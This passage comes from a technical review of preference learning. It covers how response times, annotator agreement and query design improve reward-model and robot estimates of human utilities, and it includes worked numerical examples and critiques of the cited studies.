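|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
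| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 |

The error is also uneven, inflating a gap of 0.5 by almost 80% but a gap of 3 by about a third, so weak preferences would look too strong relative to strong ones.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid this by adding up the answers before dividing. For each answer, they calculate

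loss = time × x² / 2 − choice × x

where x is the ratio that the analyst's model predicts for that query. They then look for the model with the lowest total loss. For repeated answers to one query, the lowest total is at the sum of the choices divided by the sum of the times, which is the right ratio. For answers to different queries, the features connect them, so no query has to appear twice. The method doesn't assume a particular distribution of response times, but the model must be flexible enough to match the true ratio for each query.

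Echenique, Fallah and Jordan also tested their method on real response times, from an experiment in which people chose between money now and money later. They trained a model on 100 of each person's choices and predicted another 40. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, and were better than those of a model trained only on choices. Using response times also made participants seem more patient.

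About 95% of the observed response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which is less convincing than it sounds because the drift-diffusion model implies that only about 80% should. The model probably overestimated how much the times would vary. As with Hellmann and Pachur's gambles, a model can describe response times imperfectly and still be useful for estimating preferences.

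### Protecting the estimate from errors in the times

Developers usually train reward models, the neural networks that estimate utility, on large sets of queries, each answered once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed a method for this setting in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. They start from the idea of predicting the mean decision time for each query, then choosing the gap so that the gap times the predicted time matches the average choice.

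Any error in the predicted time directly causes an error in the estimated gap. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the boundary is 1, so the average choice is 0.96 and the mean decision time is 0.48. If the analyst predicts a mean time of 0.6, the estimated gap is 0.96 / 0.6, or 1.6.

Sawarni and colleagues correct for this with a rough first estimate of the gap, which the analyst can get from choices alone. Their method minimises the average of

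(choice − (time − predicted time) × rough gap − gap × predicted time)²

Suppose the rough estimate is 1.5. The recorded times average 0.12 less than predicted, so the correction adds 0.12 × 1.5, or 0.18, to the average choice. The new estimate is (0.96 + 0.18) / 0.6, or 1.9. More generally, the remaining error is:

error = (true mean time − predicted time) × (true gap − rough gap) / predicted time

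This multiplies the error in the predicted time by the error in the rough gap, so two moderate errors leave only a small one, and the estimate is exactly right if either input is. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. Sawarni and colleagues show that, with enough data, their estimates are as accurate as if the analyst had known the true mean times.

They also compared how fast the errors grow as preferences get stronger. For utilities that are weighted sums of features, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the weights when using choices alone, but only linearly when response times are included. The table above shows the same difference for a single query, where increasing the gap from 2 to 3 multiplies the required number of answers by about seven with choices alone, but by less than one and a half with response times.

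Sawarni and colleagues assume that all respondents share the same utilities and that choices and response times follow the drift-diffusion model. Hard trade-offs can therefore distort the estimated gap despite the correction, even when the predicted times are accurate.

Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the answers and times, so their experiments don't test this. In the first experiment, the true utilities were weighted sums of features, and in the second they came from randomly generated neural networks. The third used real images and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 preferences between AI-generated images, but took the true utilities from an existing scoring model and generated both choices and times from the drift-diffusion model. Their method had the smallest errors in all three, and in the first, the errors of the choice-only method grew rapidly as preferences got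 stronger.

### Averaging people who disagree

Annotators don't all share the same utilities, and datasets often don't record who gave which answer. This can make choices misleading even when there are plenty of them. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer chatbot response A and 30% strongly prefer B, and everyone has a boundary of 1:

| Share of people | Utility of A minus utility of B | Choose A | Mean decision time |
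|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 30% | −2 | 2% | 0.48 |

The average gap is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2, or −0.25, so B has the higher average utility. But A gets 52% of the choices, so the Bradley–Terry rule would put A ahead by 0.03, and collecting more answers wouldn't correct this.

Dividing the average choice by the mean decision time doesn't solve the problem either. It puts A ahead by 0.04 because it gives more weight to people who take longer, and those people have the milder preference.

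Echenique and colleagues found a way to recover the true average in their 2026 paper. They give each answer a weight that depends on its decision time, count it as positive for A and negative for B, and take the average. For a boundary of 1, the weights are:

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

For quick answers, the weight is close to 1/time − 1. With these weights, each person's answer equals their true gap on average, although a single answer isn't enough to determine it, since someone with a gap of 0.5 will sometimes answer quickly and sometimes choose B. The average over everyone therefore matches the true average gap, whatever the mix of preferences and even if each person answers only once. In the example, it would settle at −0.25. Echenique and colleagues prove that no other smooth set of weights has this property.

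The weights depend on the boundary, which the analyst has to estimate as well. Echenique and colleagues use the quickest answers for this, because how soon they appear depends mainly on how far the evidence has to travel. They average exp(−λ × time) over all answers, where λ is a large number that makes slow answers count for almost nothing. Writing L(λ) for this average, the boundary is approximately:

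boundary ≈ −ln L(λ) / √(2λ)

This approaches the true value slowly as λ grows. When nobody has a preference and the boundary is 1, a λ of 8 gives 0.83. Combining two values of λ works better:

boundary ≈ (ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)) / √(2λ)

In the same case, this gives 1.00. A larger λ needs more data, however, because fewer answers are quick enough to count.

Relying on quick answers makes the method vulnerable to accidental clicks. A click at 0.1 counts as much as nine answers at 0.5 or nearly 60 answers at 1. Accidental clicks split evenly between the two sides would mostly cancel out in a large sample, though they would still distort the estimated boundary. If more of them landed on the left, they could easily outweigh the real preferences.

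Non-decision time is also a problem, because it delays even the quickest answers. If it is constant, a formula with three values of λ can estimate and remove it. It isn't constant for long texts, so Echenique and colleagues suggest adding a feature for reading difficulty to the utility model. But such a feature would push people towards one response or the other, instead of slowing them down whichever response they prefer, as a long text should.

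### The test on 98 people

Echenique and colleagues tried the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people, from the same kind of experiment that Echenique, Fallah and Jordan had used. Each choice was between a smaller amount of money today and $10 after a delay of a day to a year. The model had one weight for the extra money and one for the delay. The researchers sampled these answers without using any information about who had given them, and tried to recover the 98 people's average weights.

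The comparison covered only the direction of the weights, meaning how much people cared about money relative to delay. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same. With 5,000 answers, the method that also used response times reached about 0.998, while the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993–0.994. These values put the estimates about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees from the target, respectively. The improvement is small, apparently because people in this experiment didn't differ enough to make the choice-only estimate much less accurate.

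Echenique and colleagues also calculated the target from choices, by fitting the Bradley–Terry rule to each person's answers and averaging the results. It is encouraging that response times helped to recover a target calculated without them. But each person's fitted weights include their scale, so the target gives more influence to people who answer consistently. Matching it therefore can't show whether the method correctly measures how much each person cares. The method could in principle work with one answer per person, but a sample of 5,000 contained about 51 per person.

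In simulations, where the true average was known, the error of the choice-only method stopped shrinking as the sample grew, while the new method's error kept falling. The new method did only moderately worse when the boundary had to be estimated than when it was known.

### If boundaries differ

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, but in the models fitted for the bandit tests, the estimated boundary varied from person to person. Among the 42 people who chose between food gambles, it ranged from 0.72 to 2.47, so the most cautious person required more than three times as much evidence as the least cautious. Among the 31 people who compared snacks, it ranged only from 0.76 to 1.40.

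Echenique and colleagues show that when boundaries differ, their first formula for the boundary settles on the lowest one in the population, because the quickest answers come mostly from the least cautious people. Everyone else then gets almost no weight. Suppose the lowest boundary is 1, and one respondent has a boundary of 2 and a gap of 0.5. Their answers will usually be slow, and on average will count as a gap of only about 0.06. A developer who wanted the average preference of all annotators would get something closer to the average of the least cautious ones.

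The error is small if the boundaries are close together. Echenique and colleagues also suggest estimating a separate boundary for each group likely to differ, such as people who used different interfaces. This helps only if the developer knows which groups differ in caution. The developer could estimate each person's boundary from several of that person's answers, but then the answers would no longer be anonymous.

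Even if everyone has the same boundary, averaging their utilities is meaningful only if the same amount of noise corresponds to the same amount of utility for each person. Otherwise, people can care unequally yet make the same choices in the same times, as Ana and Ben do.

Still, ignoring strength of preference has its own drawback. Echenique and colleagues cite a proof by Gölz and colleagues that no amount of choice data guarantees finding the option with the highest average utility. With a scale of 5, a method that uses only choices may, in the worst case, pick an option with about 40% of the highest average utility.

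### Adapting to a new person

A developer may want to predict a new user's preferences rather than the average user's. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, on the preferences of many people. Given a few answers from someone new, it predicts that person's next choice without further training.

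With choices alone, predictions for some people provably stay wrong, however many answers the network is given. The network in the proof averages each person's choices and then applies one fixed multiplier to each feature or combination of features. But average choices level off as preferences get stronger. With a single feature and a scale of 1, weights of 1, 2 and 4 give average choices of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4. Response times solve this because the ratio of choice to time doesn't level off.

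The proof covers a very simple one-layer network, so it doesn't show that a larger transformer would fail. Ordinary logistic regression can recover one person's weights, up to their scale, from enough choices. Response times would probably help Sun and colleagues mainly by letting them collect fewer answers from each new person.

### Ranking times instead of modelling them

All of these methods depend on how long each response took, so they must assume a precise relationship between response time and the utility gap. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of the times. It assumes that, among similar comparisons by the same person, faster answers tend to indicate stronger preferences.

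The method divides the comparisons into groups, for example by annotator or by text length. Within each group, it ranks them from fastest to slowest and puts an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom. It then trains a reward model to make the observed rankings as likely as possible.

Suppose an annotator prefers response A to B after 20 seconds and response C to D after 40 seconds. If the reward model gives A a lead of g over B and C a lead of h over D, the probability of the observed ranking is:

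P = exp(g) / (exp(g) + exp(h) + 1) × exp(h) / (exp(h) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents the imaginary comparison, since exp(0) = 1. The probability is 49% when g is 2 and h is 1, 37% when both are 1.5, and 22% when g is 1 and h is 2. Training therefore pushes the model towards a larger gap for the faster answer. The imaginary comparison keeps both gaps positive, so the model also learns which response the annotator chose. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule, so a developer can mix answers with and without recorded times.

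Using only the order of response times limits the effect of distractions. If an annotator takes a phone call during their slowest answer, the ranking stays the same whether the call lasts a minute or an hour. A call during a quick answer would still make it rank as the slowest. The method also discards information, since answers after 20 and 21 seconds produce the same ranking as answers after 20 and 200 seconds.

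Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on simulated choices and response times. They divided the answers into five groups and gave each group a random speed, to mimic five annotators working at different paces. ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it, depending on how they simulated the answers. The advantage was largest when choices and times contained no noise, and smallest when they came from the drift-diffusion model.

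Comparisons with other methods show why grouping matters. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all the times together, ResponseRank did only slightly better than the Bradley–Terry model. A method that estimated gaps directly from the times did worse than using no times, because it treated fast annotators as having strong preferences. Shuffling the times also made ResponseRank worse, so its advantage comes from the times and not just from how it is trained.

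### Real times in MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses, with four annotations for each pair. They trained reward models using several indicators of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether reward models can identify good responses.

| Sign of a strong preference | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with choices only |
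|---|---|
| Faster response | No useful improvement |
| Annotator said "clear", not "slight" | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| More of the four annotators agreed | 3.0 points higher |

The response times did not help, even though the researchers ranked each one only against times from the same annotator on texts of similar length. But with data on agreement between annotators, the model matched the choice-only result using about 30% fewer pairs.

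Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation form may have obscured any link between response time and preference strength. Besides the choice itself, the recorded time included the time annotators spent stating how strong their preference was, rating the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justifying their choices.

This explanation is plausible because the effect of preference strength on response time is probably small by comparison. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, people who disagreed with each other took about 6 seconds longer over an average pair than people who agreed. If two decisions differ by 6 seconds and the time spent on the rest of the form has a standard deviation of a minute, the faster decision would have the shorter total time in only 53% of cases. With a standard deviation of 10 seconds, this would rise to 66%. Written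 justifications could even reverse the order if people write more when they feel strongly.

But the form may not be the whole explanation, since differences in reading time and hard trade-offs could also have hidden the effect of strength. Annotators' own statements about strength didn't help much either, and slow form-filling can't explain that. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that these statements are noisy, and that the method can rank two answers by stated strength only if one was "clear" and the other "slight".

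The success of agreement also doesn't show that the method would work with cleaner response times. Agreement combines four people's judgments, so it can reveal when one annotator made a mistake, while a response time comes from the same person as the choice. Agreement may also reflect a shared tiebreaker rather than a strong preference, as it seems to have in the kidney experiment. And measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair.

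Developers could test the explanation by recording when an annotator chooses a response, before answering any other questions on the form. They could then check whether the annotator's faster answers are more likely than slower ones to match those of the other three people who judged the same pair. If they are not, the extra steps were not the main problem.

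## Choosing questions people can answer, and when to stop

A robot learning from its own user can choose each query, unlike a developer training on an existing dataset, who has to accept whatever queries it contains. The robot can avoid queries the user would struggle to answer, and stop when another answer would teach it too little to justify the user's time.

### Volume removal

In the late 2010s, robotics researchers often chose queries by volume removal. The robot starts with many hypotheses about what its user values and gives each one a weight. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the chance that the user would give that answer if the hypothesis were true. A hypothesis under which the answer had a 90% chance keeps 90% of its weight. The robot asks the query that would remove the most weight on average, given its current weights.

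Suppose the chance of answer A, averaged over the hypotheses, is p. If the user picks A, the hypotheses lose a share 1 − p of their total weight, and if the user picks B, they lose a share p. The expected loss is:

volume removed = p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues showed that a query with two identical movements always reaches the maximum. Under every hypothesis, the two answers are equally likely, so either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis. Their relative likelihoods stay the same, so the robot learns nothing.

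Volume removal had still worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the robot's search usually finds a query that scores higher than similar queries but not the highest overall, and such a query can be more informative than the top-scoring one. But nothing in the method keeps the robot from choosing movements that are almost identical, such as those with plate speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

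### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing queries by information gain instead:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

The person's uncertainty is an average over the hypotheses. Both uncertainties are entropies, the measure that Swait and Adamowicz used for complexity. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses and can ask one of three queries:

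| Query | Chance of A under each hypothesis | Volume removed | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical movements | 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Fairly clear choice | 90% and 10% | 0.5 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Certain choice | 100% and 0% | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The robot can't predict the answer to any of these queries, so its uncertainty about each answer is 1 bit. Volume removal depends only on what the robot can predict, so it rates all three equally. Information gain also accounts for whether the person will know what to answer.

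However, the robot calculates the person's uncertainty from a choice model instead of measuring it. If it uses the Bradley–Terry rule with a fixed scale, it will treat a choice between options of similar utility as difficult but miss other kinds of difficulty. Shubatt and Yang's model predicted that people would choose the better phone plan 95% of the time in one comparison but 56% in another with the same saving. If a rival hypothesis predicted the reverse, an answer would provide 0.71 bits in the first comparison and 0.01 bits in the second. A robot with a fixed scale would expect the same amount of information from both.

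Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by how accurately it models the person. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) focuses on this model and proposes a different formula for how people respond, which developers can combine with any method of choosing queries.

### Why questions get harder

Information gain favours easy questions, but the robot runs out of them as it learns. Suppose it wants to know how long a delay its user would accept for an extra 10 centimetres between the arm and nearby obstacles. Movement A stays 10 centimetres further away than movement B but takes 2 seconds longer. If each second is worth 1 unit of utility and the scale is 1, the robot would expect to learn this much:

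| Delay the user would accept | Utility gap | Chance of choosing A | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 seconds | −2 or 2 | 12% or 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 1 or 3 seconds | −1 or 1 | 27% or 73% | 0.16 bits |
| 1.5 or 2.5 seconds | −0.5 or 0.5 | 38% or 62% | 0.04 bits |

Once the robot has ruled out the extreme hypotheses, the remaining ones nearly agree about what the user wants. A query can separate them only if they disagree about which option the user prefers, and on such a query the user is close to indifferent whichever hypothesis is true.

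The robot can widen the gap by making the movements more different. If A stays 40 centimetres further away but takes 8 seconds longer, the gaps in the last row become −2 and 2, and the expected information returns to 0.47 bits. But a small kitchen may not have room for this, and the user now faces a larger trade-off. The query is also no easier by Shubatt and Yang's measure. For a user who would accept 2.5 seconds, the ease is 0.11 with both the original movements (0.5 / 4.5) and the larger ones (2 / 18).

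In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing queries by information gain reduced wrong answers most among the early queries. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) also note that the first queries are more informative than later ones in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*.

### Adding an "About Equal" button

An "About Equal" button partly fixes volume removal. With three possible answers, the robot expects to remove the most weight, two thirds, when all three are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users followed the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 1, so they would answer "About Equal" 46% of the time when the movements were identical. This is too often for identical movements to reach the maximum. But volume removal still doesn't favour easy questions, as these calculations for two equally likely hypotheses show:

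| Utility gap under each hypothesis | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (identical movements) | 0.64 | 0 bits |
| −1.3 and 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.28 bits |
| −4 and 4 | 0.54 | 0.90 bits |

A robot using volume removal would now choose the query in the middle row, but it would still rank showing identical movements above asking the easy question in the last row.

This fits the simulation results. The button improved volume removal, but the robot learned faster with information gain in all four tasks, whether or not users had the button.

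### Easier questions in a user study

Bıyık and colleagues then compared the two methods with real people, who had to choose one of the two movements in each question. Fifteen people judged the behaviour of a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged the movements of a Fetch robot, a wheeled robot with one arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the movements apart.

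| Result for information gain | Car | Tossing robot | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions easier to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer pairs that looked the same | Yes | Yes | Not significant |
| Participants preferred the learned behaviour | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

For the last row, participants watched one movement for each method, based on what the robot had learned from it, and said which suited them better. The researchers left out the Fetch robot because calculating its best movement would have taken too long.

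Using the participants' own judgments is a strength of this study, since nobody knew their true utilities. But the significance test for ease seems to treat the ratings as independent, although each person gave 30 per task, so the difference in ease is less certain than reported.

Volume removal is also a weak baseline. In the simulations, questions chosen at random led to only slightly more wrong answers than those chosen by information gain, though random questions often repeat what the robot already knows. The user study didn't include random questions, so it can't show how much more information gain helps people than simply avoiding nearly identical options would.

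It also can't show that the robot learned more because the questions were easier. The robot would learn nothing from a choice between two identical movements, even if the person never made a mistake.

### A rule for stopping

A robot could keep asking harder questions that provide less and less information. Bıyık and colleagues decide when it should stop by giving each query a penalty in bits. The robot subtracts the penalty from each query's expected information gain and picks the query with the largest result. It asks that query if the result is zero or more, and otherwise stops. If every query in the obstacle example had a penalty of 0.1 bits, the robot would ask when the best query was expected to provide 0.47 or 0.16 bits, and stop when it was expected to provide 0.04.

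The rule seems short-sighted because it considers only one query at a time. Several queries might be worthwhile together even if none is worthwhile alone. Bıyık and colleagues argue that this can't happen:

1. Suppose every available query costs more than the information it would provide now.
2. The answers in a series overlap in what they teach, so the series can't provide more information than the total its queries would each provide if the robot asked them now.
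3. The series therefore costs more than it provides, and the robot should stop.

The robot has no reason to stop if, on average, the benefit of asking some query is at least as great as the burden.

But step 2 holds only if the robot fixes the series in advance. A robot that chooses each query after seeing the last answer can sometimes do better. Suppose it doesn't know whether its user cares about the kitchen or the garden. A general question about which matters more gets the right answer 90% of the time, so it provides 0.53 bits. A detailed question about either the kitchen or the garden gets a reliable answer from someone who cares about that area and a random answer from someone who doesn't, so it provides 0.5 bits.

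If each question must provide at least 0.54 bits to be worth asking, the robot should stop under the rule. But suppose it asks the general question first and then a detailed question about whichever place the user named. The detailed question then has a 90% chance of being about the right place and provides 0.9 bits. Together the two questions provide 1.43 bits, more than the 1.08 needed to make both worth asking. The rule can therefore make the robot stop too early when the answer to a general question would help it choose the next one.

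A robot that stops once the best query isn't worth the time and effort it takes can also stop too early if people improve with practice, because answering that query might make later answers faster and more reliable. Fatigue has the opposite effect, so it gives the robot no reason to continue past that point.

Even an imperfect stopping rule could save people a lot of work. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh asked ten people 150 queries about each of two tasks, but judged that 70 were enough for the simulated car to drive safely and sensibly and 100 were enough for the tossing robot.

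### What a second costs in bits

The stopping rule doesn't specify how to weigh a person's time against information. For each of 100 simulated users, Bıyık and colleagues found the cost that would have stopped the questions when learning levelled off, then used the average for another 100 simulated users. The robot's total information minus total cost was then close to the best possible in all four tasks. But a cost set this way reflects only how fast the robot learns, so it would be the same whether a user enjoys or resents the questions.

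They also tested a cost that was lower when the two movements differed mainly on one feature. Such queries involve little trade-off, so people should find them easy. But a robot that asks only these queries may not learn how its user balances features against each other. If it asks whether the user would like more distance from obstacles at the same speed, it will learn that they like distance, but not how much speed they would give up for it.

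When a person has a fixed amount of time, the developer can choose the queries with the most expected information per second. *Beyond Labels* (2026) does this for queries about images and words. The researchers measured crowdworkers' response times and modelled the expected time for each type of question as increasing linearly with the number of items shown.

This can favour a different query from the one with the largest information gain minus cost. Suppose a robot can ask long or short questions for 40 seconds, and each type keeps providing the same amount of information:

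| Question | Information | Time | Information per second | Total in 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.5 bits | 10 seconds | 0.05 bits | 2 bits |
| Short | 0.3 bits | 4 seconds | 0.075 bits | 3 bits |

If the developer subtracts 0.02 bits for each second a question takes, the long question scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 bits and the short one 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22. The robot would choose the long question and learn less overall. The penalty is too low because the robot could gain 0.075 bits per second from short questions. With a penalty of 0.075 bits per second, the short question scores zero and the long one −0.25, so both approaches favor the short question.

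The time per query should include any time the person spends waiting for it. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh report that a method which designed one query at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per query, depending on the task. Their own methods picked ten queries at once from a list of ready-made movements and took about 3 seconds per query. If a person needs 10 seconds to answer, a query from the slower method takes at least 46 seconds in total, and a batch query takes about 13. The batch query is then a better use of time if it provides more than 28% as much information. It usually provides less information than a query designed on its own, because it can't be chosen using the answers to others in the batch, but probably not that much less.

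A simpler solution is to fix the number of queries. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of possible patient outcomes, and the number of questions is set to reflect how much time they have. The method also counts only information about the treatment effects it has to estimate. This matters for stopping too, because some information is more useful than other information. For example, if a robot can't change its speed, there is no use in accurately estimating how fast its user would like it to move.

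Mental effort is harder to convert into bits, because a questionnaire score of 25 out of 100 has no obvious equivalent in bits and two queries that take the same time can differ in how tiring they are. A developer could instead offer people a choice between ten hard queries and a larger number of easy ones for the same pay. If most people are indifferent at 15 easy queries, a hard query is about one and a half times as burdensome as an easy one, counting time and effort together.

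### Close questions under a time limit

For a system that learns only from choices, asking about options that the person values almost equally might seem best, because choices reveal little about large differences in value. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* compares a design that prioritizes these close queries with one that treats all queries as equally informative.

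In one simulation, the system could ask 50 queries, however long they took. A design that favoured close queries, and was given the person's true preferences, was better at finding the best option when preferences were moderately strong. In later simulations based on three sets of human data, the system had limited total time and had to estimate which queries were close. Favouring close queries gave worse results on all three datasets.

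The researchers give two reasons. Close queries take longer, so the system can ask fewer of them, and it can't reliably identify them before it knows the person's preferences. But the drift-diffusion model suggests that slowness alone doesn't explain the result. For someone with a boundary of 1, it predicts:

| Utility gap | Mean decision time | Information per unit of time from choices | Information per unit of time from choices and response times |
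|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

(These columns use Fisher information about the gap, the same measure of precision as for ties, not bits.)

A query with a gap of 0 takes about twice as long to answer as one with a gap of 2, but its answer provides 14 times as much information, or about seven times as much per second. The system's poor guesses about which queries were close may therefore have hurt the results more than the extra time did. The simulations changed both conditions at once, so they can't separate the two effects.

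Response times make the problem easier, as the last column shows. If the system learns from choices and response times together, a second of decision time is equally informative whatever the gap. The system then has little reason to look for close queries, which it can't identify reliably anyway.

When people compare long texts, the time they take depends more on how much they have to read than on how close the options are. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, each pair took about a minute and a half, and disagreement was associated with only about 6 extra seconds. A developer with limited annotator time would save more of it by choosing shorter responses than by avoiding close pairs, as long as the shorter responses still show what the developer needs to learn.

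### Telling people what to look for

A robot can also make a question easier without changing its options, by explaining what the question is meant to find out. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026, *Asking Smarter Questions*) studied this with a robot that had already learned from demonstrations. People who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything at once. Someone who concentrates on keeping a mug of coffee away from a laptop may let the robot's arm pass close to a person, and the robot may infer that the demonstrator doesn't mind this.

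Information gain can make this worse. If the robot is 99% sure that its user doesn't mind, even a question that would settle the matter has an expected information gain of only 0.08 bits. A stopping rule that requires more than 0.1 bits per query would prevent the robot from ever asking it, even if the robot is wrong about the user.

Merker and colleagues therefore correct the robot's beliefs before the first query. They keep what the robot learned about features the demonstrations covered well, treat neglected features as unknown, and assume irrelevant objects don't matter. In simulations, this improved the learned reward by 13% after five queries and 11% after ten, compared with the usual method.

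They then tested corrected beliefs and explanations with 12 people. Everyone completed four conditions in different orders, answering ten queries about each of two tasks in each condition. The researchers gave participants four goals for a simulated robot carrying coffee: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. In half of the conditions, the researchers explained before the queries which feature the robot was unsure about, such as distance to the laptop, and asked participants to focus on it.

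| Condition | Workload (0–100) | Improvement in learned reward | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual beliefs, no explanation | 24.7 | – | 2.75 |
| Corrected beliefs, no explanation | 25.1 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| Usual beliefs, explanation | 17.6 | 1.55 | 2.17 |
| Corrected beliefs, explanation | 17.2 | 5.84 | 2.08 |

The workload score is the average of the six NASA Task Load Index ratings. The learned reward measures how well the movements the robot now rates highest meet the four goals. Its improvement is measured relative to the top row, then divided by how much the improvement varied between participants. The improvement of 5.84 is therefore large and consistent, but not necessarily four times as big as the others.

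The robot did not always learn more from easier questions. Correcting its beliefs improved learning without making the questions easier or reducing workload. Explanations improved learning and also made the questions easier. In the two middle rows, the robot learned about equally well, but workload was more than 7 points lower with the explanation. The robot learned most from questions that combined both changes.

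Participants ranked the conditions with explanations higher on average, but the differences in rank were not statistically significant.

The explanations may have helped for two reasons. Participants could concentrate on one feature, and Merker and colleagues' method also assumes that they did. The robot picks movements that differ on that feature and treats each answer as being about that feature alone. The experiment changed what people attended to and, at the same time, how the robot used their answers, so it can't show how much each contributed.

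The set-up also favoured explanations. Participants already knew that the robot should stay away from the laptop, so the explanation let them compare how far each movement stayed from it instead of judging the movements on four goals. The explanations always named the right feature because the researchers had generated the flawed demonstrations themselves. A robot that misjudged what its user had neglected would direct the user's attention to the wrong feature.

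Focusing on one feature also has a drawback, because people who ignore everything else can't show how much that feature matters compared with the others. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, learning with explanations peaked after a few queries and then got worse. The robot kept giving more weight to the feature it was asking about, at the expense of those it had already learned. Some participants noticed the same problem. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked being the one to balance the goals.

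Limiting what people consider may not matter much over ten queries, but a robot that asks more should eventually let them consider everything again. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot learns, though they haven't tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions would confuse people. Participants might also infer that a feature is important because the robot mentions it. The researchers could check by repeating some queries without the explanation and seeing whether the answers change.
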